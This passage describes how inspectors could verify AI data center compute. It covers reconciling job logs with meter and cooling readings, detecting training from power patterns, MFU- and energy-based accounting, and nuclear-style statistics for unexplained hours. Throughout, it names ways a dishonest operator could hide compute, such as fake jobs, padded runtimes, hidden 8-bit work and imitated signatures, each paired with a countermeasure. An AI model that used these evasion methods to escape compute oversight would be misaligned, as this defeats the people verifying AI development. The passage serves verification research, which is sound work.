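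The cooling system provides another check because nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. The 40 servers give off 0.4 megawatts, enough to warm 10 liters of water a second by almost 10 degrees Celsius. Inspectors can calculate the heat leaving a hall from the flow of cooling water and how much the water warms as it passes through. If the water carries away much more heat than the power metered at the racks would produce, some machines may have another power supply. The check can reveal servers powered by a hidden generator if they share the cooling system with the others. However, some heat may leave in the air, and fans and pumps add some of their own.

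Fast building meters may also detect the rhythm of training. A large run alternates about once a second between calculation, when power is high, and communication, when it falls. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) estimated them using simulated power readings. Its method follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so a utility meter that records every 15 minutes would be too slow.

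They also assumed an operator who knew the detection method and controlled everything behind the meter. Extreme variation in the work per cycle was the only one of eight ways to hide training that succeeded. Its strongest form concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small training experiments, this variation also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

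These figures probably don't apply to a small unlogged job in a busy data center. One training run accounted for 90 percent of the computing load in the main simulations and at least 20 percent in the tests of dilution. The 40 extra servers would account for about 2 percent. Unlogged inference also lacks the rhythm. The operator could install batteries large enough to smooth out the load, a case the simulations did not cover. But batteries would not reduce the average power, so the servers' energy use would still appear in the building's total.

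## Matching measured activity to logged jobs

Once inspectors have a register of the accelerators and readings of when each one was working, they can compare both with the job log to find activity that doesn't belong to any logged job. Bookkeepers call this kind of comparison reconciliation.

Similar comparisons have exposed incomplete logs. In August 2005, a Spanish research center was part of a European computing grid whose gateways logged the jobs they handled. Kant (2005) added up the gateway logs for the center and got 4,327 jobs, while the center's own records showed 14,233. Users could submit jobs without going through a gateway, and some gateways didn't publish their logs. Even if every entry was correct, the gateway logs left out about 70 percent of the jobs.

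### The procedure

1. Fix the period and the boundary. The period might be November in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the boundary might take in every accelerator in the declared buildings.
2. Put the job log, the meter readings and the repair records on the same clock.
3. List every accelerator in the register, with its node and the hours it was on site.
4. Divide each accelerator's time into short intervals, and use the meters to mark each interval as active or not.
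5. Use the job records to mark each interval as logged or not.
6. Sort the intervals into the four possible outcomes and add up the hours in each.

Using UTC avoids errors from clock changes. On the American east coast, clocks went back an hour on November 1, 2026, so November had 721 hours in local time. At a site with 16,320 accelerators, the extra hour adds 16,320 accelerator-hours to the month's total.

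Records on different clocks cause larger errors. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, combined GPU readings with Slurm logs from a 448-GPU cluster at MIT. The GPU timestamps were in US Eastern time and the scheduler's were in UTC. They lined up the starts and ends of jobs and found an offset of five hours until mid-March 2021 and four hours after that.

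If inspectors missed a five-hour offset between the job log and the activity measurements, job 70412, the engineer's 512-accelerator job, would seem to have 2,560 accelerator-hours of activity with no job record at one end and 2,560 logged accelerator-hours with no activity at the other. The same five-hour mismatch on every job suggests a clock error rather than hidden work.

Meter readings usually don't include a job number. In *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs*, Cornelius, Cross and colleagues (2025) matched a year of GPU readings from Polaris, the Argonne supercomputer, to jobs. Each reading had a node name and a time, so they looked up which job held that node at that moment. They processed 3.2 billion rows this way with standard data tools and about 500 lines of code. An inspector's ledger with one row per accelerator per hour would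 have fewer than 12 million rows for a month at a site with 16,320 accelerators, so data volume shouldn't be an obstacle.

Cornelius and colleagues then summarized the data for each job, which suited their study of power use. The summaries leave out readings from times when a node had no job, and inspectors need those readings.

### Four outcomes

| | Logged | Not logged |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | Work with a job record | Work missing from the log |
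| **Not active** | A failed, waiting or padded job | Idle, broken or switched-off hardware |

If an accelerator was active during an interval with no logged job, the log is incomplete. The work may still be harmless, so inspectors should look for another record of it, such as burn-in results, before they count the time as unexplained.

Logged intervals with no measured activity often have ordinary causes. A program may crash or hang while Slurm continues to hold its nodes. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of language-model serving on a shared cluster, reports that 38 percent of launches on four H100s succeeded, compared with 72 percent on one. Jobs that are working properly can also leave accelerators unused. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports uneven and unsteady use of the GPUs allocated to jobs.

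Another possible cause is deliberate padding. An operator with unlogged work to hide could add fake jobs to the log, or overstate the length of real ones, until the logged hours matched the measured activity.

Padding can fool inspectors who compare only totals. Suppose node 5 sits idle for a day under a fake job while node 9 runs an unlogged program. The log and the meters both show a total of 192 accelerator-hours, but inspectors who check each node separately find 192 logged but inactive hours on node 5 and 192 active but unlogged hours on node 9. Honest errors can cancel in the same way, for example when a job hangs on one node while a technician runs an unlogged test on another.

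Matching by node wouldn't catch a fake job recorded on node 9 itself, since the hidden program would then have a job record. That log would be complete but inaccurate, and inspectors would have to check whether the declared job could have used those hours.

### A worked ledger

The invented data center from the sampling example has 2,000 declared nodes with eight accelerators each. Over a 30-day month, they provide 11,520,000 accelerator-hours. Slurm's records classify 88 percent of this time as jobs, 3 percent as down, 4 percent as maintenance and 5 percent as idle. Inspectors walking the racks find another 40 nodes, which add 230,400 accelerator-hours and bring the total to 11,750,400.

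The inspectors' meters show activity in every category. In the table, "documented" means that a job record or another record, such as a test result, explains the activity.

| Category | Accelerator-hours | Share active | Active hours | Documented | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated to jobs | 10,137,600 | 95% | 9,630,720 | 9,630,720 | 0 |
| Down | 345,600 | 5% | 17,280 | 0 | 17,280 |
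| Maintenance | 460,800 | 60% | 276,480 | 126,720 | 149,760 |
| Idle | 576,000 | 2% | 11,520 | 0 | 11,520 |
| Not in Slurm | 230,400 | 90% | 207,360 | 0 | 207,360 |
| **Total** | **11,750,400** | **86%** | **10,143,360** | **9,757,440** | **385,920** |

An inspector who compared only totals would see 10,143,360 active hours and 10,137,600 logged hours. They differ by less than 0.1 percent, so the log would look almost perfect. Sorting the same hours into the four outcomes gives a different picture:

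| | Logged | Not logged |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | 9,630,720 | 512,640 |
| **Not active** | 506,880 | 1,100,160 |

The accelerators did 512,640 hours of work that the log omits. In the totals, 506,880 hours of inactive jobs almost exactly cancel it.

Inspectors next ask the operator for other records of the 512,640 hours. Suppose the maintenance time came from 800 nodes that each spent three days in a maintenance reservation, and 480 of them were active throughout. The operator produces test results for 220 of the active nodes, with serial numbers and times that agree with the meters. The results account for 220 × 8 × 72, or 126,720 hours. The other 260 active nodes have no test results, which leaves 149,760 hours of maintenance activity unexplained.

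The operator should get credit only for the nodes and times listed in its records. If inspectors had accepted a note reading "maintenance tests, November", they would have excused all 276,480 hours.

After these deductions, 385,920 accelerator-hours remain unexplained, or 3.3 percent of the site's total. More than half of them come from the 40 nodes that Slurm didn't list. Without the physical count, inspectors would have found only 178,560 unexplained hours, and without the meters they would have found none. Whether these hours matter depends on the agreement's threshold and on what inspectors learn when they ask about them.

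### Shared nodes and short jobs

The example assumes that each job has its nodes to itself. Many sites let several jobs share a node, and SchedMD warns that adding up node time then counts the same node more than once. Counting accelerators avoids this, but inspectors need to know which accelerators each job had.

Slurm's accounting database may not record which GPUs a job used. In an old support ticket, *exact TRES allocations/affinities are not stored anywhere*, SchedMD confirmed that it did not. Wickham (2020), in *Unable to determine GPU allocations per node from accounting records*, described a test job with 100 GPUs on 19 nodes. Its record gave both totals but not the number of GPUs on each node. Newer versions may record more, so inspectors should run a small test job on the site's own version and check what it stores.

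Scripts can link GPU readings to jobs by labeling them with job numbers, but according to Princeton University's *GPU Job Statistics*, the labels can be wrong if two parts of the system number the GPUs differently. In Princeton's example, GPU 0 in one list is GPU 2 in another, so an incorrect setting would attach a job's number to readings from the wrong GPU. The university also warns against using the method where several jobs share a GPU.

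Serial numbers are a safer way to identify chips. AMD's *Slurm integration* describes software that can label readings from AMD GPUs with the serial number and the Slurm job, so inspectors can match each reading directly to the hardware register. The Slurm labels are off by default, so the operator would have to turn them on before the period begins.

Suppose 100 nodes each run a job on two of their eight accelerators for a month. If inspectors treated each whole node as logged, the other six accelerators on every node could run anything for a combined 432,000 accelerator-hours, which is more than all the unexplained time in the worked ledger. Inspectors should therefore count only the allocated accelerators as logged, and use chip readings or the node's power draw to judge whether the others were working. The two sides could also agree that jobs on large clusters must take whole nodes, as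 jobs on Polaris already do.

Short jobs cause a similar problem with time. If inspectors marked an hour as logged whenever any job ran during it, one five-minute job per hour would be enough to hide a program running in the other 55 minutes. That program could run for 660 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. Checking one-minute intervals instead mostly prevents this.

With intervals that short, though, even accurately logged jobs rarely match their records exactly, because programs take time to load and to stop. Inspectors can allow a minute at each end, but they should keep track of the total time allowed. For 100,000 jobs a month on eight accelerators each, it comes to about 27,000 accelerator-hours.

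Inspectors also need a rule for handling brief spikes in the readings. Kimpson's detector, which checks for departures from declared work, starts an alarm only when three of five consecutive samples look abnormal and ends it after five normal ones. Inspectors could use a similar rule to decide when a node becomes active.

### Merging logs from several schedulers

At a site with several schedulers, inspectors have to combine all the job records into one ledger before they can conclude that an hour of activity is unlogged. Research computing centers have done this for two decades. EGI's *Grid Accounting* describes a common record format used by a federation of European research centers, whose sites send their records to a central system called APEL. Every record must include the site, job number, start and end times, and run time, but the number of nodes is optional.

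Inspectors would have to extend this format because it has no field for the names of the nodes a job ran on. Serial numbers would be better than names, since two schedulers may use different names for the same server.

They would also need different rules about dates. APEL counts only completed jobs and assigns each one to the month it ended. Under that rule, a 512-accelerator training run that started on November 11 and finished in mid-December would be missing from November's total, although it used 245,760 accelerator-hours that month. For reconciliation, inspectors also need records of jobs still running when the month ends.

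Two records can also describe the same work. The computing grid that processes data from CERN's particle collider uses "pilot" jobs, which reserve processors and then run other jobs inside them. Minutes of a June 2016 meeting of WLCG, the grid's organization, list an expected overhead of 0 to 1 percent for pilots and state that anything higher should be investigated. For one experiment, CMS, they record an unexplained gap of 30 to 40 percent. They also record that, because of a bug, one of the two databases did not multiply the running time of some jobs by the number of processor cores they used.

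Slurm running inside Kubernetes has the same two layers. If inspectors accepted a Slurm worker Pod's record as a job record, any program on that node would seem to be logged. They should therefore use Slurm's own job records for Slurm worker Pods and Kubernetes history for the other Pods. If several records cover the same accelerator and interval, inspectors should count that time only once.

In the worked ledger, archived Kubernetes history for the 40 extra nodes could account for up to 207,360 of the unexplained hours, though the operator would still have to say why it hadn't declared those nodes.

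Merged records rarely agree perfectly, even when nobody is hiding anything. In *Black Box Testing of APEL*, Jones (2017) wrote new software to read the original logs for work run under four systems at the University of Liverpool in September 2016, and compared the results with APEL's figures. The counts differed by three jobs out of about 271,000, and the total amount of work differed by 0.3 percent, within the 0.5 percent Jones had hoped for. Jones suggested that time zones, rounding, jobs at the edge of the period and slightly false assumptions might account for the gap.

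Almost all of that gap came from one system, where the number of jobs differed by one but the amount of work differed by nearly 1 percent. Inspectors should therefore compare each scheduler separately and check hours as well as job counts.

Fixing such differences can take months. According to WLCG minutes, a CERN scheduler's logs and a new accounting tool gave different job counts in October 2025. By March 2026, WLCG reported that the two agreed much better, but a "big discrepancy" remained between the tool's summary and APEL. An operator that needs time to correct its records is therefore not necessarily stalling.

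The checks at Liverpool and CERN compared logs with a ledger built from those same logs, so they could detect records lost between the two but not work that was never logged.

### Missing meter data

Meters fail, and software sometimes stops collecting readings. Inspectors should mark intervals with no readings as missing rather than inactive, then calculate the result twice, once counting those intervals as active and once as inactive.

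Suppose that 100 nodes listed as idle in the worked ledger had no readings for two days. Inspectors would not know how many of the 38,400 accelerator-hours on those nodes were active. If they had counted all of them as inactive, the true unexplained total could be from 385,920 to 424,320 hours. Other instruments can narrow the range. For example, if the chips' energy totals barely rose over the two days, and the inspectors trust those totals, the nodes were probably idle.

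The pattern of missing data matters as well as the amount. A network fault can plausibly explain the loss of readings from a whole room. If readings disappear mainly from nodes with no logged jobs, inspectors should find out why.

Some monitoring systems leave out the data that inspectors need. The MIT dataset that Yao and colleagues used has power readings only for GPUs assigned to jobs, so they assumed a constant 40 watts for every other GPU. This was a sensible way to estimate the cluster's total power, but a ledger built from that dataset could not show a GPU that was active but not logged. Readings were also missing for some allocated GPUs. Even with the clocks aligned, the number of GPUs with readings was in some minutes less than 86 percent of the number Slurm had allocated.

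Inspectors can test the whole procedure by having staff run a known program outside Slurm on a few randomly chosen nodes, then checking that those hours appear in the ledger as active but unlogged. A similar test exposed a badly prepared version of Kimpson's detector, which flagged only 0.17 percent of samples of known training, while a properly prepared version flagged them all.

### What the operator has to disclose

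To complete the ledger, inspectors need the following information from the operator:

- A list of every scheduler that can place work on accelerators, with its nodes and job records.
- The start, end, nodes and number of accelerators per node for each job.
- The times when nodes went down, entered maintenance or left a scheduler.
- Test results, repair tickets and other records of work outside the schedulers.
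- The location of each meter, and the dates when anyone repaired or replaced it.

Inspectors don't need to know who ran a job or what it was for. EGI's format makes the user's name optional, and an operator could replace names with codes. Inspectors also don't need the scripts that start jobs, which *OmniPilot* excluded for privacy reasons, but without them job records reveal little about the software. Of 500,000 jobs in that study, only 903 were identifiable from their records as resembling vLLM, a program for serving language models.

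Matching hours of measured activity to logged jobs requires much less access than re-running a workload to check it. Scher and Thiergart point out that the Verifier would need the code in some form to re-run a workload. But even a log without names can be sensitive. A rival could learn from it when a company started its largest training run, how many accelerators it used and how often the run failed. Detailed power readings can be sensitive too, but they can stay on site because the ledger needs only a mark for each interval.

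The operator can protect the log by committing to its records before showing them. It gives the inspectors only a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Job records are predictable enough that someone could guess their contents and check each guess against the hash, so the operator should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. The inspectors then choose intervals when their meters showed activity and ask to see the matching records. The operator can't invent a job to fit an interval, because the job's hash would not be among those it had already handed over.

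*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach for data entering and leaving a cluster. Devices on the cables record hashes, and an auditor can later demand some of the original data, which goes to a facility designed to check it without exposing it. To limit how much sensitive data an operator has to keep, Baker and colleagues suggest a related method in which the Verifier picks from a list of hashes without seeing the contents, and the Prover stores only the chosen items. They also suggest short storage periods, perhaps only days when inspectors find no discrepancies. That may be too short for a monthly ledger unless inspectors do the matching throughout the month.

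With sampling, inspectors would see only a small part of the log. In the worked ledger, 3.8 percent of active hours are unexplained, so a random sample of 78 active hours would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one unexplained hour. Estimating the unexplained share takes a much larger sample, about 5,600 hours for a margin of error of half a percentage point.

If inspectors need an exact total, the two sides could do the matching on a computer that both have examined and that never leaves the site. It would hold the full job log and the meter readings, but show inspectors only the hours in each of the four outcomes and a list of the nodes and times with activity but no logged job. The operator would then have to produce documents for those entries but could keep the rest of its log private.

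## Checking that declared jobs needed the hours they claim

A ledger can match every active hour to a logged job and still miss hidden work if the operator logs more hours for a job than it needed. Suppose a training run on 217 nodes finishes in 40 days, but the operator logs it as taking 50 and uses the last ten to train a different model on the same nodes. The accelerators are busy throughout and every node has a job record for every hour, so the ledger shows no unexplained hours.

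An operator can also pad a job by exaggerating the work it involved. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, with a possible defense against each:

- The operator claims to have run the same workload more often than it did. Inspectors can search the declarations for duplicates and near-duplicates, and require them to be rare.
- The operator submits code with calculations that have no effect on the result, and leaves them out of the real run. Inspectors can look for such calculations with a compiler or an AI model that reads code. They can also check whether the trained model performs as well as its declared computing would predict.
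- The operator declares that it served a model whose answers it can predict more cheaply. Inspectors can ask for the intermediate results that only the full calculation produces.

Baker and colleagues expect the useless calculations to be the hardest to catch. All three defenses concern what the job computed, but inspectors also need to know how many accelerator-hours the computation should have taken.

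### Three options for compute accounting

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into operations the model needs. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. MFU leaves out these repeated operations, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes them.

The gap between HFU and MFU can be large. Training passes data forward through the model, then works backward to find how to adjust it. *Innata-0* (2026), a report on a system that includes a video-generating model, uses the common approximation that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. A training step then takes as many operations as three forward passes, and repeating the whole forward pass raises this to four, which would make HFU a third higher than MFU.

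Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the computing at a site with the amount that declared work explains. All three assume that inspectors have separately verified the declared operations, for example by re-running samples.

| Option | Total computing | Computing that declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A: Assume efficient execution | Active accelerator-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU) |
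| B: Convert power into operations | Hardware operations, estimated from power and other measurements | Declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU) |
| C: Match physical signatures | Active accelerator-hours | Hours with the signature expected of a verified workload |

A physical signature is a pattern that a workload produces outside the chip, such as its power draw or network traffic over time.

### Option A: assuming an efficiency

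Suppose an operator declares that it trained a model with 50 billion active parameters (the numbers the model uses for each piece of text) on 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. *InfraRSI* (2026), a paper on tuning training software, counts six operations per active parameter per token, plus a further amount for attention, which this example ignores. The run therefore needed 3 × 10^24 operations. If each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, close to that of an H100, the time needed at 50 percent MFU is:

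**3 × 10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600 × 0.5) = 1.67 million accelerator-hours**

At 40 percent MFU, the same run needs 2.08 million accelerator-hours. On 217 eight-accelerator nodes, it would take 50 days at 40 percent MFU and 40 days at 50 percent. An honest operator whose code reached 40 percent would have the same job log as a dishonest one whose code reached 50 percent and who used the remaining 417,000 accelerator-hours for undeclared work. At 50 percent MFU, those hours could supply 7.5 × 10^23 operations, a quarter of the declared run's total.

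The formula is uncontroversial. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) divides a model's operations by MFU in the same way to compare the cost of different model designs. The difficulty is choosing the MFU. Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate, so that an operator can't gain hidden hours by being more efficient than inspectors assumed. However, a high estimate leaves honest operators with slower code unable to explain some of their hours.

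Published figures suggest there are many such operators. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) describes a review of large GPU clusters inside NVIDIA, where training MFU averaged about 20 percent over two weeks. The company considers 35 to 50 percent healthy. The paper also covers 608 training jobs on H100s, which averaged 25.1 percent. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives 48 to 52 percent for mid-sized models, but on only four H100s, where chips spend little time communicating over a network. The table applies several published figures to the example run.

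| Work measured | MFU | Hours for the example run | Left over if inspectors assume 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized models on four GPUs (*Neurograf v1*) | about 50% | 1.67 million | 0 |
| 49 jobs on 1,024 GPUs each (Pedersen and colleagues) | 35.0% | 2.38 million | 0.71 million |
| Four training workloads after tuning (*InfraRSI*) | 30.0% | 2.78 million | 1.11 million |
| All 608 jobs (Pedersen and colleagues) | 25.1% | 3.32 million | 1.65 million |
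| The same four workloads before tuning (*InfraRSI*) | 17.4% | 4.79 million | 3.12 million |
| Nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs each (Pedersen and colleagues) | 13.6% | 6.13 million | 4.46 million |

If inspectors assume 50 percent MFU, an honest run of this size that achieves less than about 18 percent will have more than 2.88 million unexplained accelerator-hours, the low end of "large-scale". Assuming a lower MFU is no safer. If inspectors assumed 25 percent and the operator reached 50, the operator could hide 1.67 million hours, as many as the declared run actually used.

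Model design explains part of the spread. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that such a model needs many GPUs to hold all its parameters, but the computation per token doesn't grow in proportion. Communication therefore takes up a larger share of the time, and MFU is lower than for a model that uses all its parameters.

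Simple mistakes can affect the hours a job needs as much as design does. In one robotics job on 256 GPUs, Pedersen and colleagues found that someone had left a debugging setting on. Removing it raised utilization by a factor of 2.5, so the same work would have needed about 60 percent fewer hours. A dishonest operator could exploit this by declaring the slow version of its code and running the fast one. Inspectors who timed the declared code would confirm that it was slow, but not that the operator had run it.

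Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce false alarms. Inspectors could assume the best MFU achievable in practice for that kind of work, rather than a large overestimate, and they could help the operator reach it. Helping could mean handing technology to a rival, but the operator could pay for it, since faster code would save it money. The tuning in *InfraRSI* made the four workloads 1.83 times faster on average, which suggests that such help can make a big difference. Even then, their mean MFU was only 30 percent, so inspectors who assumed 50 percent for every job would still accuse many honest operators.

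### What an MFU figure counts

Two operators can report different MFUs for identical runs if they count different operations. In *Innata-0*, one stretch of training has an MFU of 25.3 percent if only the main model's operations count, and 31.0 percent if the operations of a fixed component that processes the video are included. An agreement would have to specify which operations count, or the operator could choose the definition that would justify the most hours.

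The peak rate also depends on the number format. Chips do arithmetic faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, twice as fast at peak on an H100. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) measures its 8-bit runs against the 16-bit peak to make the figures comparable, and warns that they don't show utilization of the 8-bit peak. An operator that declared 16-bit training but used 8-bit arithmetic might finish in half the hours, so inspectors have to confirm the format, and perhaps the peak rate too. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing chips with known reference chips, or taking some apart and scanning them, in case the manufacturer is helping the operator.

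Reinforcement learning makes the accounting harder. A model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the model then learns from the results. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up this process, reports MFU only for the chips that do the learning. The time those chips spend waiting for answers lowers the figure, which excludes the operations and chips used to generate the answers. Suppose a job has 100 nodes for learning at 30 percent MFU and 300 for generating answers. An inspector who credited only the learning operations would calculate 7.5 percent for the whole job. The operator also has to declare the generated answers, so that inspectors can credit the work that produced them.

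Utilization probably varies most when serving a finished model. Baker and colleagues' range of below 1 percent to around 90 percent covers both serving and training. Reading a prompt keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but generating the answer is slower because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Operators may also accept low utilization in order to answer users quickly. If inspectors assumed 50 percent utilization for a service that ran at 5 percent, they would credit it with only a tenth of the hours it used.

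Even an honest count of operations can be badly wrong. One job on 288 GPUs in NVIDIA's review reported an MFU of 54 percent, which made it look like one of the best performers. Counters on the chips suggested 26 percent, and Pedersen and colleagues traced the difference to software that overcounted the model's operations by a factor of about three. The corrected MFU was 18 percent. If the operator of the example run made the same mistake, inspectors using option A would credit the run with 5 million hours instead of 1.67 million, and the excess would be enough for a large-scale violation.

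The counters that exposed this error record the share of time that a chip's matrix-arithmetic units are active. Pedersen and colleagues multiply that share by the ratio of the chip's current clock speed to its maximum, which gives a utilization figure without any information about the model. The figure includes repeated operations, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU. In tests on simple matrix multiplications, it was usually within a few percentage points of the true value. This would be a strong check on declared operations if inspectors could trust the readings, but the readings come through the operator's software.

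### Option B: converting power into operations

In Option B, inspectors measure the energy the chips used, multiply it by the number of operations a chip performs per joule, and compare the result with the declared operations. This way, they don't have to guess how efficient the operator was.

Inspectors also have to allow for repeated operations. If the example run repeated every forward pass, its 3 × 10^24 declared operations would become 4 × 10^24 on the hardware. If the power readings implied a total of 5 × 10^24, inspectors who accepted an HFU-to-MFU ratio of 4/3 would have 1 × 10^24 left to explain. With the strictest ratio, 1, they would have 2 × 10^24 left, half of it from the legitimately repeated forward passes. Baker and colleagues propose that operators agree not to exceed a set ratio. A ratio of 1 would make training considerably less efficient, but it suits serving, where programs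 normally have nothing to repeat.

Converting energy to operations is much less certain. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an A100 and found a 25-fold range, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format made the most difference, about 13.5-fold. The values being multiplied made nearly a twofold difference, and zeros used the least energy.

Confirming the format narrows the range for 16-bit work to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, which still leaves room for a lot of hidden work. If the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, it could draw anything from 144 to 287 watts. Uncertainty about the chip's background power adds another 41 watts. An operator whose declared work used as little energy as possible would therefore have up to 184 watts to spare. Hidden 8-bit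 operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so that power could run about 361 trillion of them a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The chip would also have time to run them, because it can do 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit work and is free 58 percent of the time.

That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes everything favors the operator at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 41 percent of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have used. The true limit for a determined operator is probably somewhere between 41 percent and the upper limit.

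More information would bring the upper limit down:

- If inspectors re-ran the declared work on their own chips and measured its energy, the limit would fall from 116 to 34 percent of capacity. This works only if they know the clock speed of the operator's chips. Otherwise it stays near 100 percent.
- If the hidden work had to be like the real language-model layers that Kimpson and colleagues tested, rather than multiplication by zeros, it would fall to 7.1 percent.
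- If inspectors could also rule out the background power of a cold, unused chip, it would fall to 5.9 percent.

At a site with 10,000 accelerators, 5.9 percent would equal 590 chips running at their peak rate, or 1,180 at 50 percent MFU. This is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues haven't extended their formula to many chips. They also read energy from the chip's own counter, whereas an external meter would include power supply losses, making the estimate less certain.

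Baker and colleagues also note that a power reading may fit several explanations. In their simplified example, the reading from one server fits either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and the reading from another fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually run 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It would then have the declared results and an equal amount of hidden work.

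Their remedy is to accept only efficient combinations, where no other arrangement would have produced more of one workload without producing less of another. The declaration in the example would fail because swapping the two workloads would have doubled the output of both. An honest operator would usually want the efficient arrangement, but it may have had to use whichever servers were free. Inspectors would therefore need to allow some tolerance at sites with several kinds of chip.

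### Option C: matching physical signatures

Under option C, inspectors count an hour as explained if the chip's signature fits a workload they have verified. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors learn what signature to expect by running the workload on similar chips they control, or by predicting the signature with a theoretical model. Kimpson instead recorded declared work on the same chip that the detector later monitored.

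The detector worked well when its recordings covered all the declared work, but it could still flag honest operators' work as undeclared. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged every sample of that work. With only a short recording from a single session, it flagged an average of 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. An operator that serves many models would have to let inspectors record each one over several sessions.

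Recordings from elsewhere may not be an adequate substitute. Kimpson tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's training classifier on the new recordings. One flagged all the declared prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 percent of it but missed an entire training run hidden beside ordinary serving. The two studies used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain some of these errors, but inspectors couldn't have known which error to expect.

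An operator might also imitate a signature. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator could run a declared workload in fewer hours without changing how it looks from outside, then use the time saved for hidden work with the same pattern. They don't offer a finished defense, but recommend research into whether such attacks are possible and which extra measurements would defeat them.

In Kimpson's results, the hardest disguise to detect was training that used whatever capacity ordinary serving left free. The detector flagged all of it, but the lowest score was 0.658, just above the alarm threshold of 0.629. An operator who could test disguises against the detector might find one that scores below the threshold.

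Whole-building signatures are less specific. Other work with a rhythm like training's could also trigger the detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated data center power. A match would therefore show that something like training was running, but not that it was the declared job.

Options A and C are stronger together. If an operator found a way to run its code faster than inspectors assumed, option A alone would leave it with spare hours. Baker and colleagues point out that the faster code might have a different signature, which would alert inspectors.

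### Parts that don't exist yet

In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the research needed before a government could rely on these methods. Later experiments have made progress on some of this research, mostly on single chips.

| Missing part | Option | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable estimate of the best achievable MFU for a given job and cluster | A | Published figures and theoretical models exist, but leave wide margins of error |
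| A test for useless calculations in declared code | A and B | Only proposals, such as having an AI model read the code |
| A way to confirm clock speed without trusting the operator | B | Kimpson and colleagues consider no current method ready to deploy |
| A limit on hidden computing across many chips | B | The existing formula covers one chip |
| Signatures for everything a large operator runs | C | Kimpson tested one small model on one GPU |
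| Sensors and server enclosures that resist tampering | B and C | Researchers have used laboratory probes, which the operator could not touch |
| Small computing clusters that both sides trust | All | Needed to re-run declared work in confidence, but not yet built |

Inspectors can already use a simple form of option A by crediting a range of hours rather than a single figure. For the run on 217 nodes, they could accept 1.67 million hours as necessary at 50 percent MFU and ask the operator to show why its code needed the other 417,000.

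## Judging and investigating hours that remain unexplained

Inspectors at the hypothetical data center with 2,000 declared nodes matched a month's measured activity to job records and test results, but could not explain 385,920 accelerator-hours. Inaccurate meters, untidy paperwork or a forbidden training run could have produced some of those hours. Nuclear inspectors have faced similar uncertainty for decades, because a plant that processes uranium or plutonium rarely ends a year with exactly the amount recorded in its books.

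### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountants call the difference between the books and the measured stock "material unaccounted for", or MUF. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines it for one area of a plant over the time between two stocktakings:

**MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory**

The sum in parentheses is the amount that should be there according to the books. If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300, ships 200 and then measures 597, its MUF is 3 kilograms.

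If a plant handles only countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. If it processes powders, liquids or gases, inspectors expect some MUF because no measurement is exact. A data center has both kinds of quantity. Accelerators are countable, so a missing or extra serial number needs an explanation however accurate the meters are. Inspectors estimate active hours from meter readings, so they should expect some discrepancy, as they do with powders.

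To judge a MUF, the IAEA combines the uncertainties of all the measured quantities into one standard error. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, the MUF will be within two standard errors of zero about 95 percent of the time, and within three about 99.7 percent of the time. Inspectors typically set the alarm threshold at two or three standard errors, depending on how many false alarms they can accept.

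The same test works for unexplained hours. The site had 11,750,400 accelerator-hours in the month. If the standard error of the measurement is 1 percent of that total, or 117,504 hours, the gap is 3.3 standard errors, which is enough to trigger either alarm. If it is 3 percent, or 352,512 hours, the gap is only 1.1 standard errors.

A lower threshold produces more false alarms. If inspectors test 100 sites every month and look only for excess activity, they should expect about 27 false alarms a year with a threshold of two standard errors, even if nobody cheats. A threshold of three would reduce that to one or two, but inspectors would miss more real gaps. The table shows the chance that a real gap of 385,920 hours would trigger an alarm.

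| Measurement error | Threshold of two standard errors | Threshold of three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all hours | 90% | 61% |
| 3% of all hours | 18% | 3% |

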